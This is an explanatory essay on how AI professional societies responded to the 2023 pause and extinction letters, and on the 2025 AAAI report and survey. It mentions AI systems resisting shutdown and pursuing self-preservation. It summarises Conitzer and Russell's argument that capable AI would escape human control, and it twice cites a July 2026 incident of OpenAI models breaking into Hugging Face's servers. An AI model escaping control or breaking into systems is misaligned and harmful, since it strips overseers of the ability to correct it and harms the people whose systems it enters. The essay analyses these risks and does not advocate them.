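Nineteen AAAI presidents called their letter "Working Together on Our Future with AI". AAAI's copy is undated, but the letter seems to have appeared in early April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter and well before the statement on extinction. The presidents did not name the pause letter or the institute behind it. They offered "a balanced perspective", which suggests that they found the public debate unbalanced.

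The presidents began with the benefits. AI helps people navigate, sorts billions of letters and supports thousands of cancer screenings a day, and in the previous two years it had revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. They then listed harms, which were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors", and effects on jobs. They introduced the list with "including", so they did not claim it was complete. Of these harms, misuse could most easily lead to a catastrophe, and it was also the danger that the 2009 panel had been most willing to prepare for.

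The presidents wanted governments to:

- give scientists enough resources to study large-scale models;
- support research that combines technical and social questions;
- encourage good practice in assessing risks;
- regulate applications "insightfully";
- stop criminal uses.

The presidents wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise, to be transparent about the technologies they develop, and to share information about their work on safety, reliability and fairness. Several of these requests would help people who feared a catastrophe, because outside researchers need access to a model to test it. They would also help the presidents' own profession, which had less computing power than the companies. The pause letter's request for public funding of safety research served researchers' professional interests too, so AAAI was not unique in this.

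None of the requests would have prevented a company from training a larger model. The presidents proposed regulating what people do with AI, while the signatories of the pause letter also wanted controls on training. This difference matters if a system can be dangerous before anyone uses it.

The presidents mentioned the long term once, when they urged AAAI and its members to build on existing conferences and workshops that study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI on people and society". That phrase could cover anything from employment in 2040 to superintelligence. Much like the 2009 panel, the presidents described this work as already under way and asked for more of it. They neither repeated nor withdrew the panel's scepticism about loss of control.

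AAAI's presidents could have described the long-term concern using their own society's publications, which had given it more space than the presidents did. The research that the Future of Life Institute cited for its claim of "profound risks" included a 2022 article in AAAI's AI Magazine about advanced AI agents interfering with the rewards that people give them. It also included a paper from the 2022 conference that AAAI ran with the ACM, on existing and near-term AI as a potential contributor to existential risk.

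### Did Bart Selman contradict himself?

Bart Selman signed both letters. The Future of Life Institute listed him third among the prominent signatories, ahead of Elon Musk, and identified him as a past president of AAAI.

He could support both texts in full. The pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the institute said it did not mean halting AI development in general. The cancer screening and protein research that the AAAI presidents praised could have continued. University researchers could have studied existing models during the six months, and better access to them would have made that time more useful.

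The two letters give very different impressions of how well researchers were coping. The pause letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The AAAI presidents wrote that researchers were "hard at work" on the shortcomings, and that in some cases AI itself could provide trusted oversight and guardrails. Researchers could be working hard and still making too little progress, but it is difficult to trust one AI system to guard another if nobody can reliably control either. Selman could only just agree with both letters, because the presidents limited their claim about AI oversight to "some cases".

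The AAAI letter gave no sign that one of its signatories, Bart Selman, endorsed the call for a six-month halt, or that another, Eric Horvitz, would later sign the statement on extinction. Selman and Horvitz had chaired the 2009 panel together.

The AAAI letter's nineteen signatures therefore shouldn't be read as votes against a pause or against taking extinction seriously. Every president since 1999 signed it, and a group that broad could probably agree only on a text that left out the most disputed questions. Opposing a pause in the letter would have been awkward for Selman, and supporting one might have kept others from signing. The letter is good evidence that AAAI's leaders agreed about research access and present harms, but it provides almost no evidence of what they thought about extinction.

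### BCS and the "force for good"

By contrast, on 7 June, eight days after the statement on extinction, BCS began inviting people to sign a letter that opened with "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". In the same sentence, the signatories predicted that AI would be "a transformative force for good" if people made the right decisions about how to develop and use it. According to Fortune (2023), BCS published the letter on 18 July with more than 1,370 signatories.

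BCS described the letter as "written and circulated by BCS" and intended to counter "AI doom". It addressed the three-sentence letter to the British government and industry, ahead of the global AI safety summit that Britain was to host that autumn. BCS asked for professional and technical standards for people who work on AI, backed by a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation". BCS said this would make "Coded in Britain" a mark of ethical, high-quality AI.

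Separately from the letter, BCS supported rules that favoured innovation, along with sandboxes, where developers can test products safely. It also wanted the government to regulate how people use AI, "not the technology itself". Rashik Parmar, its chief executive, added that the people who create and manage AI should be licensed professionals who meet standards recognised across borders. Licensing could be a stronger measure than anything the AAAI presidents proposed, because a government that required a licence could bar an engineer from working.

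#### Whose letter was it?

BCS drafted the letter, which gives it more institutional backing than the AAAI presidents' letter. The signatories included Parmar and Sharon Moore, the chair of BCS's Council, according to BCS's *The future of AI*. However, BCS reported no vote by its Council or members, and non-members could sign.

By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed. BCS had about 70,000 members, so the signatories would have been about 2 percent of the membership even if all of them had belonged. Parmar nevertheless claimed that the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" in a nightmare ending with "evil robot overlords". People who disagreed with the letter could only decline to sign it, so the total doesn't measure opinion in the profession. The same is true of the pause letter, which had twenty times as many signatures by early May.

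The published list includes people with relevant expertise. Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, and Austin Tate, a specialist in AI planning there, both signed. So did Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford, who study the ethics of digital technology. Others worked in banking, health care, the civil service and interactive art. Their support is good evidence that people outside AI research wanted professional standards, but many of them had no special knowledge of whether a superintelligent system would obey its operators.

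#### The argument against a pause

BCS based its objection to the pause letter on *Helping AI grow up – without pressing pause*, a paper by an advisory group of its fellows. The group argued that some countries and organisations would ignore a halt, giving bad actors an advantage over those who complied.

The Future of Life Institute had partly anticipated this by asking for a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors". In early 2023 few organisations could train anything more powerful than GPT-4, so cheating would have been easier to notice than in a field with thousands of competitors. But the institute did not explain how anyone would verify a halt in a country that refused inspections, and six months was very little time to negotiate a way to do it.

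Companies did not pause. Euronews (2023) reported in September that Meta had released Llama 2 and Anthropic had released Claude 2. This fits BCS's view that a voluntary halt was unrealistic. It is weaker evidence about a compulsory halt, because no government had tried to impose the moratorium that the signatories wanted as a fallback.

BCS's practical argument also does little to support its opening claim that AI was not an existential threat. Countries might ignore a ban on a dangerous technology because it gives them power, and the technology would be just as dangerous if they did. BCS needed a separate reason for the claim, but its letter gave none.

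One signatory did give a reason in the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. Richard Carter, founder of a cybersecurity company that uses AI, called the idea of extinction "too far-fetched" and said people were not in a position "where that's even feasible". He was talking about the AI of 2023, while most people who feared extinction were worried about later systems. They could have agreed with him about ChatGPT, which he compared to a knowledgeable and excitable 12-year-old. Carter also wanted people to stay involved in decisions at work, because otherwise nobody would be accountable for "some sort of catastrophic event".

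#### How the critics answered

The BBC noted, correctly, that none of the signatories was as well known as Musk or ran a major AI company. This is a weak objection, since company bosses have their own reasons to describe their products as immensely powerful. The BBC's better reservation was that even if existential threats were science fiction, some problems had already arrived or were close. It cited a prediction that AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million jobs. BCS had promised that AI would be a force for good but had said little about the people who might lose out.

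PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good' says expert-signed open letter* described the BCS letter as "more like a memo" and pointed out that it promoted Britain's reputation as well as AI's. The complaint about length is fair, because BCS denied the risk altogether, and that claim needs more support than the letter gave. The statement on extinction was even shorter, but its signatories asked people only to treat a risk as a priority, which someone can reasonably do while unsure how large the risk is.

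The BBC made the pause letter sound more extreme than it was by reporting that the signatories had suggested superintelligent AI posed an "existential risk". The body of the letter uses neither term, although both appear in titles listed in its notes. The signatories did ask whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so the BBC had not invented the concern.

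In the first half of its opening sentence, BCS said unconditionally that AI is no threat, and that half reached the headlines. BCS attached a condition, that people make the right decisions, only to the second half, where it predicted that AI would be a force for good. A more sympathetic reading applies the condition to both halves. Parmar's remarks about licensing support that reading, because he thought the outcome depended partly on who built the systems.

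BCS prefers to regulate how AI is used, but this leaves the same gap as the ACM code's rule on unpredictable risks, which applies only to deployment. Rules on use would apply too late for an incident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, unless a regulator counted a developer's own tests as a use.

### Europe's fear of dependence

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, is a research network, not a professional society in the strict sense. Its leaders focused on a different danger, Europe's growing dependence on AI from a few foreign companies. In CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023), issued on 26 June, Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and their colleagues warned that this dependence was eroding Europe's economic, strategic and cultural sovereignty, and that regulation would not solve the problem without investment.

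CLAIRE wanted Europe to catch up with the AI companies by building a "CERN for AI", a large publicly funded centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory that European countries share near Geneva. Its main comparison was with the human genome. When a single company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the genome in the 1990s, governments paid for a public effort so that the knowledge would be widely available. CLAIRE argued that AI was "too important to leave to industry alone". The signatories of the pause letter had similar misgivings about "unelected tech leaders", but they wanted to slow the companies down.

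EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, supported a similar appeal with CLAIRE, UNESCO and several research projects. Seventeen researchers wrote it after a meeting at the European Parliament on 25 May. In *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), published by IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, they compared Europe's technological dependence to the disruption of its energy supply after Russia invaded Ukraine. They worried that foreign models would not be aligned with European values, and that values such as solidarity and democracy "could break" if the dependence became permanent.

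That appeal rated the new models' abilities highly, saying that whoever controlled the technology would control "the future of science and engineering". But it considered only which people would be in control, and did not mention the possibility that nobody would be, which was central to the pause letter.

They also asked for the infrastructure to train European models "comparable to or going beyond the current state of the art". If the state of the art was GPT-4, this meant building the kind of system that the pause letter called for halting. Europe probably could not have built the computers within six months, so the two demands might not have conflicted in practice. Both European groups also raised concerns about safety. CLAIRE complained that companies and public bodies were adopting generative systems whose weaknesses nobody understood well, and the other appeal called for systematic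 study of the models' effects on society.

At least three EurAI fellows, Hector Geffner, Marco Dorigo and José Hernández-Orallo, went further than the society by signing the pause letter. EurAI's support for public investment therefore does not show that its leading members opposed a pause.

### Bodies and officers closer to the warnings

Some organisations in fields close to computing responded directly to the pause letter. *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023), a press release from BvD, the German association of data protection officers, reports that the association's chair, Thomas Spaeing, signed the letter. He regretted the lack of planning for AI's social effects and of proper risk management. BvD announced his signature under its own name on 5 April, which is stronger institutional support than the Future of Life Institute's mention of Selman's former job.

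EUROGI, the European umbrella organisation for geographic information, published a statement on "the need for a pause" in the development of large AI facilities. It called the pause letter's claims "startling" and put an exclamation mark after "all" when it repeated the question about automating away all jobs. The statement's title suggests support for a pause, but its summary of the reasons suggests some surprise at them.

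Albert Efimov also signed the statement on extinction, as chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. As with Selman, the title identifies him but does not commit the association to the statement. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both warnings as an individual. No comparable text from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence or Germany's Gesellschaft für Informatik has been found.

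### Japan's societies

On 25 April, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) published a message on large generative models. Asahi Shimbun's *ChatGPT「極めて有用」でも「うのみにしないで」 学会が声明* summarised it as advice to use the models but not believe everything they produce. JSAI called the models extremely useful but still developing, and warned that they could generate material that conflicts with social norms or ethics.

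Much of the message dealt with schools and universities. JSAI thought blanket bans would achieve nothing, but that students should not use AI to get answers without thinking for themselves. It expected researchers to do the core creative work in their own papers. It also hoped AI developers would be ambitious but restrained. Restraint might mean slowing down, but as far as the newspaper reported, JSAI did not ask for a fixed period or a limit on model size.

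Another Japanese society, the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE), came closer to discussing a pause. On 6 June, a week after the statement on extinction, its president wrote that it was "not desirable to unthinkingly stop generative AI research" (Kawazoe, 2023, *President's statement*). He wanted researchers to anticipate the consequences of their work and to check training data for legal and ethical problems. He said IEICE would contribute its technical expertise to the public debate.

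The word "unthinkingly" leaves open stopping after careful thought. Kawazoe also wrote that IEICE would "ultimately follow the conclusions of social and policy discussions", so it would apparently have accepted a moratorium if Japan's government and public had decided on one. BCS, by contrast, thought a halt could not work. Kawazoe's deference is a problem because the public needs engineers to explain how dangerous a technology might be before deciding what to do about it. He referred only to "positive and negative potential impacts" and did not say how bad the negative ones could get.

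### The responses side by side

The ACM's principles for generative AI, also from June 2023, are not in the table because they dealt with existing kinds of harm and did not answer either warning.

| Body | Date in 2023 | Authority | View of extinction risk | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI presidents | Apparently early April | The signatories | Not mentioned | Research funding, access to company models, regulation of applications |
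| BvD | 5 April | The chair's signature, which BvD publicised | Not mentioned by name; serious risks to humanity | A six-month pause |
| EUROGI | Soon after the pause letter | EUROGI's own statement | Found the pause letter's claims "startling" | A pause, judging by the title |
| JSAI | 25 April | A message in the society's name | None reported | Informed use and restrained research |
| EurAI, with CLAIRE and others | After the meeting of 25 May | Seventeen authors, with the organisations' support | Not mentioned | Public investment in large European models |
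| IEICE | 6 June | The president's statement | Not mentioned | No unthinking halt; respect for social consensus |
| CLAIRE | 26 June | A statement on CLAIRE's behalf | Not mentioned | A "CERN for AI" |
| BCS | 18 July | BCS wrote it; 1,374 people had signed by 14 July | Denied | Professional standards and well-funded regulation |

### What happened to the letters

BCS had planned to close its letter on 30 July 2023. In July 2026 it was still hosting *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, a page inviting people to add their names, with the same opening claim. An old web page is weak evidence that BCS's leaders still hold that view, but they had not changed the claim on that page.

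In Japan, the list of announcements by JSAI's ethics committee includes no revised message on generative models. The society did issue new recommendations on 13 June 2026 to mark its 40th anniversary.

The pause letter had more visible political effects than the societies' replies. Participants in a US Senate hearing cited it, and the European Parliament sent a formal reply, according to Euronews. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, said the institute had not expected such a response.

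In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, which has since attracted more than 134,000 signatures. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably. Professional societies are among the few bodies that could help establish whether such a consensus exists. Their 2023 texts would be of little use for this, since none reported asking its members what they thought.

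## What does the AAAI report of 2025 say about long-term risk?

In March, AAAI (2025) published *Future of AI Research*, the report of a new presidential panel under Francesca Rossi. In one chapter, two of the panel's members explained why machines more capable than people might escape human control. In another, a third member warned that people had been exaggerating the abilities of AI for 70 years, and the report has no concluding chapter that reconciles the two.

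### How the panel worked

Rossi, who was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, selected 24 experienced researchers, several of them veterans of the 2009 panel. Another 15 people contributed to particular chapters. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online. All the members joined monthly calls, each chapter's team held its own, and the panel met in person for one full day in January 2025. Rossi announced the report at AAAI's annual conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

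The report's 17 chapters cover subjects from computer hardware to geopolitics, and each has its own chair or chairs. Each chapter describes its subject's history, current trends and open problems, then summarises the answers to a survey that AAAI ran for the study. The panel kept the report non-technical because Rossi wanted policymakers, funding agencies and journalists to be able to read it. Long-term risk is a small part of the report. Out of more than 80 pages, the chapter on ethics and safety takes up five and the chapter on AGI takes up six.

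AAAI printed a disclaimer that the findings are the opinions of the panel's members and not of "their institutions or companies". As with the presidents' letter of 2023, the disclaimer probably refers to employers, and it leaves open whether AAAI itself agrees. Rossi signed the introduction as president, and AAAI's staff prepared the survey, but she didn't mention a vote by the Executive Council. The report therefore has the same standing as the 2009 report.

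It is also unclear how far each member agreed with each chapter. Rossi wrote that everyone worked together to choose the topics, discuss the content and comment on the chapters, but she did not say that all 25 members, including herself, had approved every page.

### Why machines might take control

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell, co-author of the 2015 article on loss of control in AAAI's magazine, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. In AAAI's report they set out the case for worrying about very capable machines in a single paragraph. Its steps are roughly these:

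1. AI may one day become more capable than people across the board.
2. People find it hard to specify objectives correctly. Conitzer and Russell called this the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat.
3. Very capable AI systems would therefore very likely pursue objectives that conflict with what people want.
4. Whatever its objective, a system would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task. Researchers call these instrumental goals.
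5. People would be unable to stop such systems.

Conitzer and Russell quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951, "We should have to expect the machines to take control."

Conitzer and Russell presented all this as the thinking of one group of researchers, but they seem to share much of it. They themselves called machines taking control "the obvious consequence" of making them more capable than people. This is a stronger claim than Russell made in a 2015 article, where he and his co-authors argued only that a small chance of disaster would justify some research. But "very likely" applies only once such machines exist, and Conitzer and Russell gave no date for that and no overall probability of a catastrophe.

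The fourth step claims more than it needs to. Conitzer and Russell called instrumental goals "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective". The IEEE committee of 2016 was more careful and treated them only as a default. For example, a program that must answer one question within a minute and then switch itself off would gain little from a second data centre. The argument is strongest for systems that pursue open-ended objectives over a long time, which are also the systems that companies would find most useful as substitutes for employees.

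The argument depends most on its fifth step, which Conitzer and Russell discussed least. People might notice a bad objective while a system is still weak enough to correct, or use other systems to contain it. Neither is certain to work, especially if the system hides its objective, but they did not discuss either in their short summary.

Conitzer and Russell did describe some evidence about the second step. Developers can now guide a language model with instructions in ordinary English. One instruction tells the model to choose the response that sounds most like what a peaceful, ethical and wise person, such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King, might say. Conitzer and Russell thought most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. This approach makes the comparison with Midas less apt, because his wish was granted literally, whereas a language model can draw on human writing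 about what wise people mean.

Conitzer and Russell still considered today's alignment methods "extremely brittle" and doubted that any of them was the right approach. Their caution is reasonable, since a system can understand what people want without having that as its objective, just as a con artist can understand his victims' wishes very well without trying to fulfill them.

### A habit of not speculating

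Conitzer and Russell attributed the field's long reluctance to discuss this simple argument to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up because researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists came to regard AI with suspicion. Before the success of deep learning, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed that their work was rigorous statistics. They learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

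This explanation matters because it affects how strongly the field's past silence counts as evidence. The silence should reassure outsiders if researchers kept quiet because they had studied the danger and found it small, but it is little evidence either way if they were protecting their reputations.

Conitzer and Russell left out the most obvious exception to their account, AAAI's own panel of 2008–2009, whose members spent about a year on the questions that researchers supposedly avoided. But the panel also partly supports their account, because its chairs published so little of their reasoning.

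More recently, a good number of leading academics have broken the habit, and Conitzer and Russell gave the 2023 pause letter as an example.

### Is the split between ethics and safety artificial?

Conitzer and Russell called it misleading to assume, as people often do, that "AI ethics" is about present harms such as discrimination and "AI safety" is about future ones such as human extinction. A self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian is a safety problem today. Building a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity is also an ethical problem, because it would be morally wrong. Their third example, a recommendation system that gradually leads its users to believe conspiracy theories, is a problem of both ethics and safety.

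The 2025 AAAI report accepts that two communities have formed, one concerned with immediate harms and the other with long-term risk. The first got a little more support from academic AI researchers, and conferences on ethics and fairness grew out of it. Some of its members distrust talk of extinction because they think companies use it cynically, to make their products seem important and to distract people from harm the companies are already doing.

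Conitzer and Russell doubted that a company gains much by announcing that its technology will end humanity. But they saw a danger in the idea that that outcome is inevitable, because people who believe this may not try to prevent it. They also agreed that immediate harms deserve attention.

Their best evidence that the schism is "artificial" is that both communities have long campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons. Technical progress has brought the two closer together as well. Conitzer and Russell gave several examples of familiar dangers that had become worse or newly practical:

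- Criminals who run romance scams use AI to change their faces during live video calls.
- Researchers made a system designed to avoid toxic molecules produce highly toxic ones, simply by flipping a sign in it.
- The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.
- Autonomous weapons had "arrived in force" on the battlefield.

They also welcomed the founding of an international association for safe and ethical AI, which held its first conference in February 2025.

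The examples show that the subjects overlap, but the two communities can still disagree about priorities. A university with money for one new professor has to choose between someone who audits hiring software and someone who studies whether models resist shutdown, and agreeing that both are ethical questions does not settle which to fund. Conitzer and Russell's point is more useful against people who dismiss one of the subjects altogether.

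Someone who reads only the three "main takeaways" at the start of the chapter could miss the argument about machines taking control. The takeaways mention cybercrime, autonomous weapons and the lack of technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's risks, but not human extinction or loss of control.

### The questions they left open

Conitzer and Russell ended with questions instead of recommendations. The one most closely related to catastrophic risk was "What might be early warning signs that AI systems are escaping human control?" They also asked what would count as "failsafe AI" and whether anyone could still formally verify an AI system's safety, or whether this was "hopeless in the age of neural networks".

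Conitzer and Russell did not mention the review boards that the IEEE committee proposed in 2016, with triggers chosen in advance, though their discussion of warning signs could have started from them. A board that had listed unauthorised escape as a trigger would have had to act in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Other questions concerned when developers should address safety, whether in a system's design, in tests before release, or through monitoring in use. Karen Myers of SRI International, who chaired the chapter on evaluation in AAAI's report, wrote that continuous monitoring is necessary because AI systems are too general and complex to test exhaustively and some keep changing after release. She also called for ways to evaluate the safety of agents that take actions in the world.

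The chairs of the reasoning chapter, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, were more hopeful about verification than Conitzer and Russell. They described research that uses formal logic to prove that small changes to an input will not make a neural network misbehave, and they expected combinations of machine learning and formal reasoning to help with AI safety. Proving that a machine will never resist its operators is much harder, partly because nobody has defined resistance precisely in formal terms.

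Conitzer and Russell's hardest questions were about whose wishes an AI system should serve. They asked how it could take account of everyone's interests, including those of people not yet born, and whether it should help someone who wants to harm others. They also worried that a system might manipulate people into wanting things that are easier to provide. If engineers measure success by how satisfied people are, a system could succeed by changing what people want.

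Finally, they asked whether AI research should go through ethics review like that for medical research, for example before someone trains a model on the whole web or offers one to children. They noted that universities, unlike companies, have no duty to shareholders, but do not build the leading models. Giving academics more computing power through partnerships with industry might create a conflict of interest.

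### How close was human-level AI?

The argument for loss of control begins with machines that surpass people, so the rest of the panel's views on such machines matter. Three outside experts contributed to the chapter on AGI: Yoshua Bengio; Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell; and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

In *Beyond big models*, an article IBM published about the survey, Brodsky quotes Rossi as saying, "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI." Rossi added that if the term implied replacing people, AI should augment human intelligence instead. Her view is about what researchers ought to build, not how a system that did replace people would behave.

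Other chapters in AAAI's report describe what the systems of early 2025 lacked. Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati wrote that large language models reason plausibly but without any guarantee that their conclusions are correct. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the chapter on factuality, reported that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge wrote that researchers had not fully achieved their 30-year-old aim of building groups of agents capable of complex coordination and long-term reasoning.

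Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia thought that a system could not learn how to act from text or video alone, and that it also had to try things and see what happened. He still saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots with human-level abilities "or beyond", and thought that researchers might already have some or even most of the components. His view supports the first step of Conitzer and Russell's argument, though his chapter was about how to build such robots rather than whether they would be dangerous.

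Rossi doubted that bigger models alone would be enough, as did most people who answered the survey's question on the subject. She told Brodsky that some models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and still fail at sums a schoolchild could do. She favoured combining neural networks with explicit rules, so that a symbolic program could check a language model's answers. Her employer, IBM, has a project on this approach, so she was not impartial, but the panel took a similar position in its chapter on reasoning.

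If these doubts were right, AGI might arrive later or need a new idea first. They would be little reason to worry less about control, because a machine that combined neural networks with logic could also have a badly specified objective, though its explicit rules might make it easier to inspect. The doubts also concern models that developers have since improved, and the AI100 panel of 2026 attributed much of that improvement to scaling.

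According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, a minority of respondents wanted to halt research on AGI until people could fully control it. Most either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Difficulty of enforcement was also BCS's main practical objection to a pause in 2023.

### Brooks on hype

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the chapter on exaggerated claims, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. He wrote that AI had gone through several cycles of hype since the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. Each time, expectations collapsed and funding dried up for some or all of the field.

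Brooks used a model from the consultancy Gartner, in which a new technology goes through a peak of inflated expectations, a "trough of disillusionment", and then a slow climb to productive use. In November 2024 Gartner estimated that generative AI had just passed its peak. He thought the latest cycle differed in that most people were encountering AI for the first time and had no means of judging the claims.

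The word "AI" is one reason for the confusion. Brooks borrowed a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which imagines a language whose only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines is "vehicle". Almost any statement about what vehicles can do would be true of only a few of them. Likewise, people hear of an impressive result from one AI system and assume that it applies to all.

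His example of the damage was self-driving trucks. Social scientists studied new occupations for the drivers who would lose their jobs, but the trucks did not arrive when predicted.

Brooks was right that such predictions have often failed, and the truck example is a good warning against precise dates. But it has little bearing on the argument in Conitzer and Russell's chapter, because a superintelligent machine that arrived thirty years late would pose the same problem of control. Brooks also gave no test for telling hype from an accurate forecast of rapid progress. He wrote that all hype bubbles burst because the essence of hype is that it goes beyond reality, which is true by definition but doesn't help identify a bubble in advance.

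Most of Brooks's complaints were about people who overstate what AI can do now. He did not call catastrophic risk hype. He mentioned loss of control once, when he cited a 2017 study, co-written by Eric Horvitz, of 30 years of press coverage of AI. The study found more optimism than pessimism throughout, along with growing concern about loss of control.

He asked how experienced researchers could remain "honest brokers" when newcomers made unrealistic claims, and whether peer-reviewed papers had any effect on social media. The survey included questions about possible remedies, such as checking claims publicly and keeping a repository of predictions about AI to test later. The repository would be useful to both sides because it would record the forecasts of people who expected too much of AI and of those who, like some researchers before deep learning, expected too little.

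### One position or several?

The chapters are compatible, since someone can think both that companies exaggerate what their current products can do and that much more capable machines would be dangerous. Conitzer and Russell also agreed with Brooks that over-promising had caused the AI winters.

But Brooks took that history as a reason to distrust bold claims, while Conitzer and Russell used it to explain why researchers had become too cautious to discuss a real problem. A policymaker who read only Brooks would probably wait for more evidence before acting on warnings about superintelligence, while one who read only Conitzer and Russell might conclude that the evidence would come too late.

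The chairs defined "alignment" differently. Myers used it to mean that users can control a system and modify its behaviour to suit their needs. Conitzer and Russell defined it as ensuring that AI helps bring about futures that people prefer. A model that helps a user plan a bombing would be aligned in Myers's sense but badly misaligned in theirs.

The report therefore contains several positions, so citing a chapter and its chairs is more accurate than citing "the AAAI report". Rossi wrote in her introduction that she wanted AI that people could use safely when the stakes were high, and was concerned that rivalry between countries could weaken global governance, but she did not discuss extinction or take a side on how soon AGI might arrive.

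The table sets these chapters beside the 2009 panel's interim report.

| Subject | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the text | Two chairs, for the whole panel | Different chairs for each of 17 chapters |
| Human-level AI | Possible in principle, according to panellists at the briefing | Mackworth: no intrinsic obstacles |
| Intelligence explosion | Overall scepticism | Not a step in Conitzer and Russell's argument |
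| Loss of control | Overall scepticism about it on a large scale | Conitzer and Russell: the "obvious consequence" of machines more capable than people |
| Main grounds | Slow progress; predictions came from futurists and novelists | Objectives are hard to specify; capable systems have reasons to protect themselves |
| Criminal and violent misuse | No known cases of the feared malware | Conitzer and Russell: several cases |
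| Exaggeration | Lay people and futurists dwell on radical outcomes | Brooks: newcomers overstate what AI can do |

The evidence changed most on misuse, where police reports now document a danger that the 2009 panel had to imagine. On loss of control, Conitzer and Russell mainly added an argument that already existed in 2009, and they cited no case of a machine escaping. Their chapter still differs greatly from the reassurance given in 2009, but it shows only what the two people in charge of it believed.

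### How people received it

Journalists paid most attention to AGI and hype. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed that opinion to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, but the panel had 25 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* distinguished the two groups in its text, but its headline generalized from the survey's respondents to most AI researchers.

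RTInsights, a trade publication, found "cautious optimism" in the same survey that Gizmodo read as a sign of failure. Both headlines are possible because a respondent can expect AGI eventually and still think the current method won't produce it. None of the three headlines was about Conitzer and Russell's warning.

The report also drew little attention from people who worry about catastrophic risk. On LessWrong, van der Weij wrote in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that he had not seen it posted anywhere. He too began with the respondents' doubts about scaling, then noted that most of them prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

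### The companion report and later statements

A task force from the Computing Community Consortium carried out a related study. The consortium is a committee of the Computing Research Association, an American body for research departments and laboratories. The task force held roundtables with AAAI Fellows, whom AAAI honours for their research, during and shortly after the 2025 conference, and met other AI researchers throughout March. In July it published *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), which it described as a complement to the AAAI panel's work.

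The report covered directions AI research could take. The Computing Community Consortium attributed its ideas to the report's authors, not the roundtable participants. AAAI Fellows influenced the report, but nobody can cite it as their collective opinion, let alone AAAI's.

AAAI's panel continued its work in public with *The Future of AI Research*, a webinar series of 14 lectures on the report. A separate series of video discussions began in December with one on AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Rossi moderated, and Hoos, Horvitz and Russell spoke. Horvitz had reported the scepticism of 2009 and Russell had just co-written the case against that scepticism, so the organisers had chosen people with different histories on the question. A discussion on Brooks's theme followed on 2 January, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel*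 (2026).

AAAI also advised the US government, under its own name, on how to make progress in AI. In reply to a request for information about AI, AAAI (2025) argued that language models had brought significant advances but had also exposed technical limits, which ideas from other branches of AI would help to overcome. It pointed out that researchers had once undervalued neural networks, which later became essential, and asked the government to fund many different approaches.

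AAAI does not appear to count either presidential panel's report among its policy documents. In 2026, its website listed the two panels separately from its "Past Policy Reports", which had only two entries, from 1994 and 1995. That list is not a complete record of AAAI's advice, since it also omits the reply to the government.

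## What did the AAAI community survey of 2025 measure, and how far can it be trusted?

Francesca Rossi's panel published the results of a survey of 475 people alongside the chapters of its report. Most of the press coverage was about one result, that 76 percent of those who answered the question doubted that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. The survey is useful evidence of what some interested researchers thought in early 2025, but a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. AAAI does not seem to have asked how likely a catastrophe is.

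### Who answered

Rossi wrote in AAAI's report that she wanted to include "the opinion of the entire AAAI community". About 20 percent of the respondents were students. Academia was the main employer for 67 percent, and corporate research for 19 percent. By region, 53 percent were in North America, 20 percent in Asia and 19 percent in Europe.

Rossi described the method only briefly and did not state how many people AAAI invited, whether non-members could take part, or what share replied. AAAI has a few thousand members, so if it invited only them, 475 replies to a long questionnaire would be quite good. If it also invited everyone who had submitted a paper to its conferences, the response rate would be much lower.

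The mix of employers matters because companies build the largest models. Company researchers may have seen unpublished results, but they also have a financial interest in being optimistic about them. Academics are freer to be sceptical but usually have less access. Rossi gave no figure for how many of the corporate researchers worked on frontier models.

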